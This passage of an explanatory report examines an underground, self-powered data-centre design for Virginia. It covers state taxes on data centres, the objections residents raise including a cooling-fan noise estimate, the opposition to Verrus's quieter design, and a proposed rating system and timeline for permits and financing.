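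Taxes have caused a separate dispute. Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment, which saves them nearly $2 billion a year, according to *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026). The state Senate tried to repeal the exemption. Spanberger and House Democrats objected that repeal would amount to breaking a contract, and the disagreement delayed the budget for months. In June the two sides agreed to keep the exemption and tax the industry's electricity use instead. Without the exemption, a campus buying $30 billion of computers would owe about $1.6 billion in sales tax at Virginia's basic rate of 5.3%.

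The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which also applies to electricity that campuses generate themselves ("self-supplied"), whether the plant is at the data centre or elsewhere. A full Renaissance campus would owe about $111 million a year, before any refund from the state's cap on the revenue it keeps. The tax expires at the end of June 2028, before such a campus is likely to open. The 30-year cost estimate for a conventional campus includes $3.3 billion for this tax, which assumes that legislators keep renewing it. If they do not, the company's claimed saving would be slightly harder to reach.

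Tax revenue gives counties a strong reason to keep approving data centres. Loudoun expects to collect $1.3 billion from them this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*), although opponents say the state's exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in. Counties would collect as much tax on computers underground as on those above ground.

### What residents object to

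The table compares the usual complaints with what Renaissance would change.

| Objection | What the design would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Data halls out of view | Coolers, stair exits and any generators or private power line |
| Noise | Quieter halls, perhaps no diesel generators to test | Cooling fans, and generators if they burn fuel |
| Electricity bills | No grid upgrades that other customers might help pay for | Higher demand for gas, if the campus uses it |
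| Water | No municipal supply | Dewatering, and any water from wells or rivers |
| Air | No diesel exhaust, if the design needs no diesel | Exhaust from the main generators, if they burn fuel |
| Land | A much smaller site for the data centre | Land elsewhere for power, and perhaps for coolers |
| Traffic | Little change once the campus opens | Many more trucks during excavation |

There is little survey evidence on which complaints matter most. In a Christopher Newport University poll, 63% of Virginians wanted laws requiring new data centres to use renewable or nuclear energy, according to Cardinal News' *New governor could see new versions of old bills* (2026). This result does not rank complaints, but it suggests that a gas-powered Renaissance campus would face opposition even without a grid connection.

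Other evidence comes from people who have already taken a side. Those at the Richmond rally worried about energy costs and the environment. In comments to the Virginia House of Delegates, residents of Goochland County mentioned the environment, health, quality of life, electricity bills, property values and data centres next to homes.

Utility bills and the environment come up more often in these accounts than the look of the buildings. If that is typical, Renaissance's most popular feature would be its independence from the grid, which doesn't require burial. One Goochland resident suggested building data centres along interstate highways, beside existing power lines and away from houses. A campus with its own power would have an even wider choice of remote sites, but there would be less reason to pay for burial there. Burial makes most sense close to homes, where it may well help. In Ashburn,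 Marx found that a screen of trees allowed residents not to think about the data centre behind it.

Noise is harder to hide, because most of it would come from the cooling fans. In the open, the sound from a group of machines falls with distance roughly as follows:

L = W − 20 log₁₀(r) − 8

Here L is the sound level at the listener and W is the machines' combined sound power level, both in decibels, and r is the distance in metres. Suppose each megawatt of heat needs a cooler rated at 85 dB, a plausible figure for a fairly quiet model. Together, 1,150 of them would produce 116 dB. At a house 500 m away the level would be about 54 dB, close to the night-time limit of 50 to 55 dB in many American noise rules. Cool night air would often allow the fans to run at half speed, which would cut the level by about 15 dB. A wall around the coolers might remove another 10 dB, if it left enough room for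 air to flow.

A small site makes the noise problem worse because the coolers are closer to the boundary. With the coolers in the middle of a square site, the boundary would be 174 m away on 30 acres and 523 m away on 270 acres, where the noise at the boundary would be about 9.5 dB lower. Developers of large conventional campuses can use their spare land as a buffer, but a Renaissance developer would have to rely on quieter fans and good walls.

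### Verrus

The developer Verrus has already tried to win people over with a better design, which would replace diesel generators with large batteries, use quieter equipment and save water through closed-loop cooling. The batteries could also help hold down power prices and let the operator run more servers on the same grid connection. Roberts (2026), in *How to build a more flexible, quieter, less obnoxious data center*, interviews the company's chief executive, Nelson Abramson, and reports that Verrus has not yet built a data centre. Both of its proposed sites, in Michigan and Oregon, face fierce opposition.

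In Lyon Township, Michigan, residents have fought the proposal for more than a year, and the developer has threatened to sue, according to local reports that Roberts links to. In Salem, Oregon, the city council started a data centre moratorium in August 2026, but it may not apply to the Verrus project that prompted it, which had stalled by the middle of that month. Roberts and Abramson also discuss recall petitions to remove officials from office. They discuss fan noise and water too, and the design evidently did not end arguments about either.

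Neither Verrus nor Renaissance can take worried residents to see a working site, so people who distrust developers have little reason to believe either company's promises of quiet fans or clean power. Some residents would oppose any data centre, however well designed.

But two sites are a small sample, and neither is in Virginia. Nobody knows how residents would have reacted to an ordinary data centre at either site, so the Verrus features may have reduced the opposition without ending it. Verrus also builds above ground and connects to the grid, so its experience doesn't show how residents would respond to an underground site with its own power station. Residents of Pittsylvania County resisted Balico's gas plant, and neighbours of a Renaissance site might also accept the data halls but object to the power station or to years of digging.

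### The planned rating system

The Renaissance System wants its planned rating system for communities and regulators to support consistency at local, state and national levels, Salivio reports. The company has not published the criteria or scoring method, or said who would do the rating.

Few county planners have reviewed an underground data centre, so a good shared checklist could help them work out what to ask about smoke control, dewatering or cooler noise. The company could sensibly write the first draft because it knows the design best.

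The licensor should not award the ratings, though, because it earns money when counties approve its licensees' projects, and a poor score could lose it a sale. It could also choose what to measure. A rating that gave points for hidden buildings and municipal water, but none for off-site land or carbon dioxide, would favour Renaissance even if every score were accurate.

Independent certification separates these roles. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers, a certifier may not design, make or install the products it certifies. The U.S. Green Building Council develops LEED, the best-known American rating for green buildings, and a separate body reviews each project. The Uptime Institute, which rates the reliability of data centres, certifies the design documents first and the finished facility later. Under its standard, on-site generators count as the primary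 power source, so the lack of a grid connection would not rule Renaissance out. Developers pay for these certificates, which creates its own conflict of interest, but a certifier with many customers loses little if one design fails.

The company could borrow this structure by publishing its criteria and letting an outside body change them and award the scores. A rating would be most useful to neighbours if it relied on a year of measurements of boundary noise, water use and emissions, and counted all the land the campus needed. Even such a rating could not replace a permit. A county could also hire its own engineer at the applicant's expense, which might be cheaper than waiting for a new national system.

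### From a first agreement to a working site

News searches in early December 2026 found no coverage of Renaissance since its launch. A "commercial agreement" could be anything from a letter of intent to a paid licence, so the first one may not commit anyone to building.

The table gives rough times for a first module with 100 MW of IT load, based on what is typical for large American projects.

| Stage | Likely time |
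|---|---|
| Investors, licence terms, land and test holes | 6–12 months |
| Zoning vote | 9–18 months |
| Site plan and building permits | 6–12 months |
| Excavation and construction | 24–36 months |
| Testing and opening | 3–6 months |
| Total | 4–7 years |

A developer would normally begin with an option on the land, a right to buy it at an agreed price if the approvals come through. Engineers would then drill test holes and turn the licensed design into drawings for that site. Virginia requires licensed engineers to seal such drawings and to work only within their own fields, so the project would need structural, mechanical, electrical and fire specialists as well as Blackwell. The air permit might take 6 to 18 months and the SCC's approval about a year. Both could run alongside the county's review.

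Raising the money could take longer than getting any permit. By the earlier cost estimates, a 100 MW module would cost about $2 billion, excluding computers. Lenders usually want a long lease with a financially strong tenant before they pay for construction, and they hire an independent engineer to check the design. The engineer would ask where the power would come from, and would want the cooling calculations and a guarantee from someone able to pay if the campus missed its targets. A tenant would want to see permits and a firm opening date.

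The first investors would therefore have to pay for the design and permits before they had a tenant or a loan. If these cost 5% of the total, the investors would risk $100 million on a type of building that nobody has completed. A smaller pilot would reduce the risk but delay the first full module.

On this schedule, if an agreement were signed at the end of March 2027, the first Virginia module would open between early 2031 and early 2034. By-right land could bring the earliest date forward to mid-2030. If Perry's bill became law, the zoning vote could not take place before July 2030, and the module would open between 2034 and 2036. A licensee could avoid that wait by starting in one of the other four states the company has mapped.
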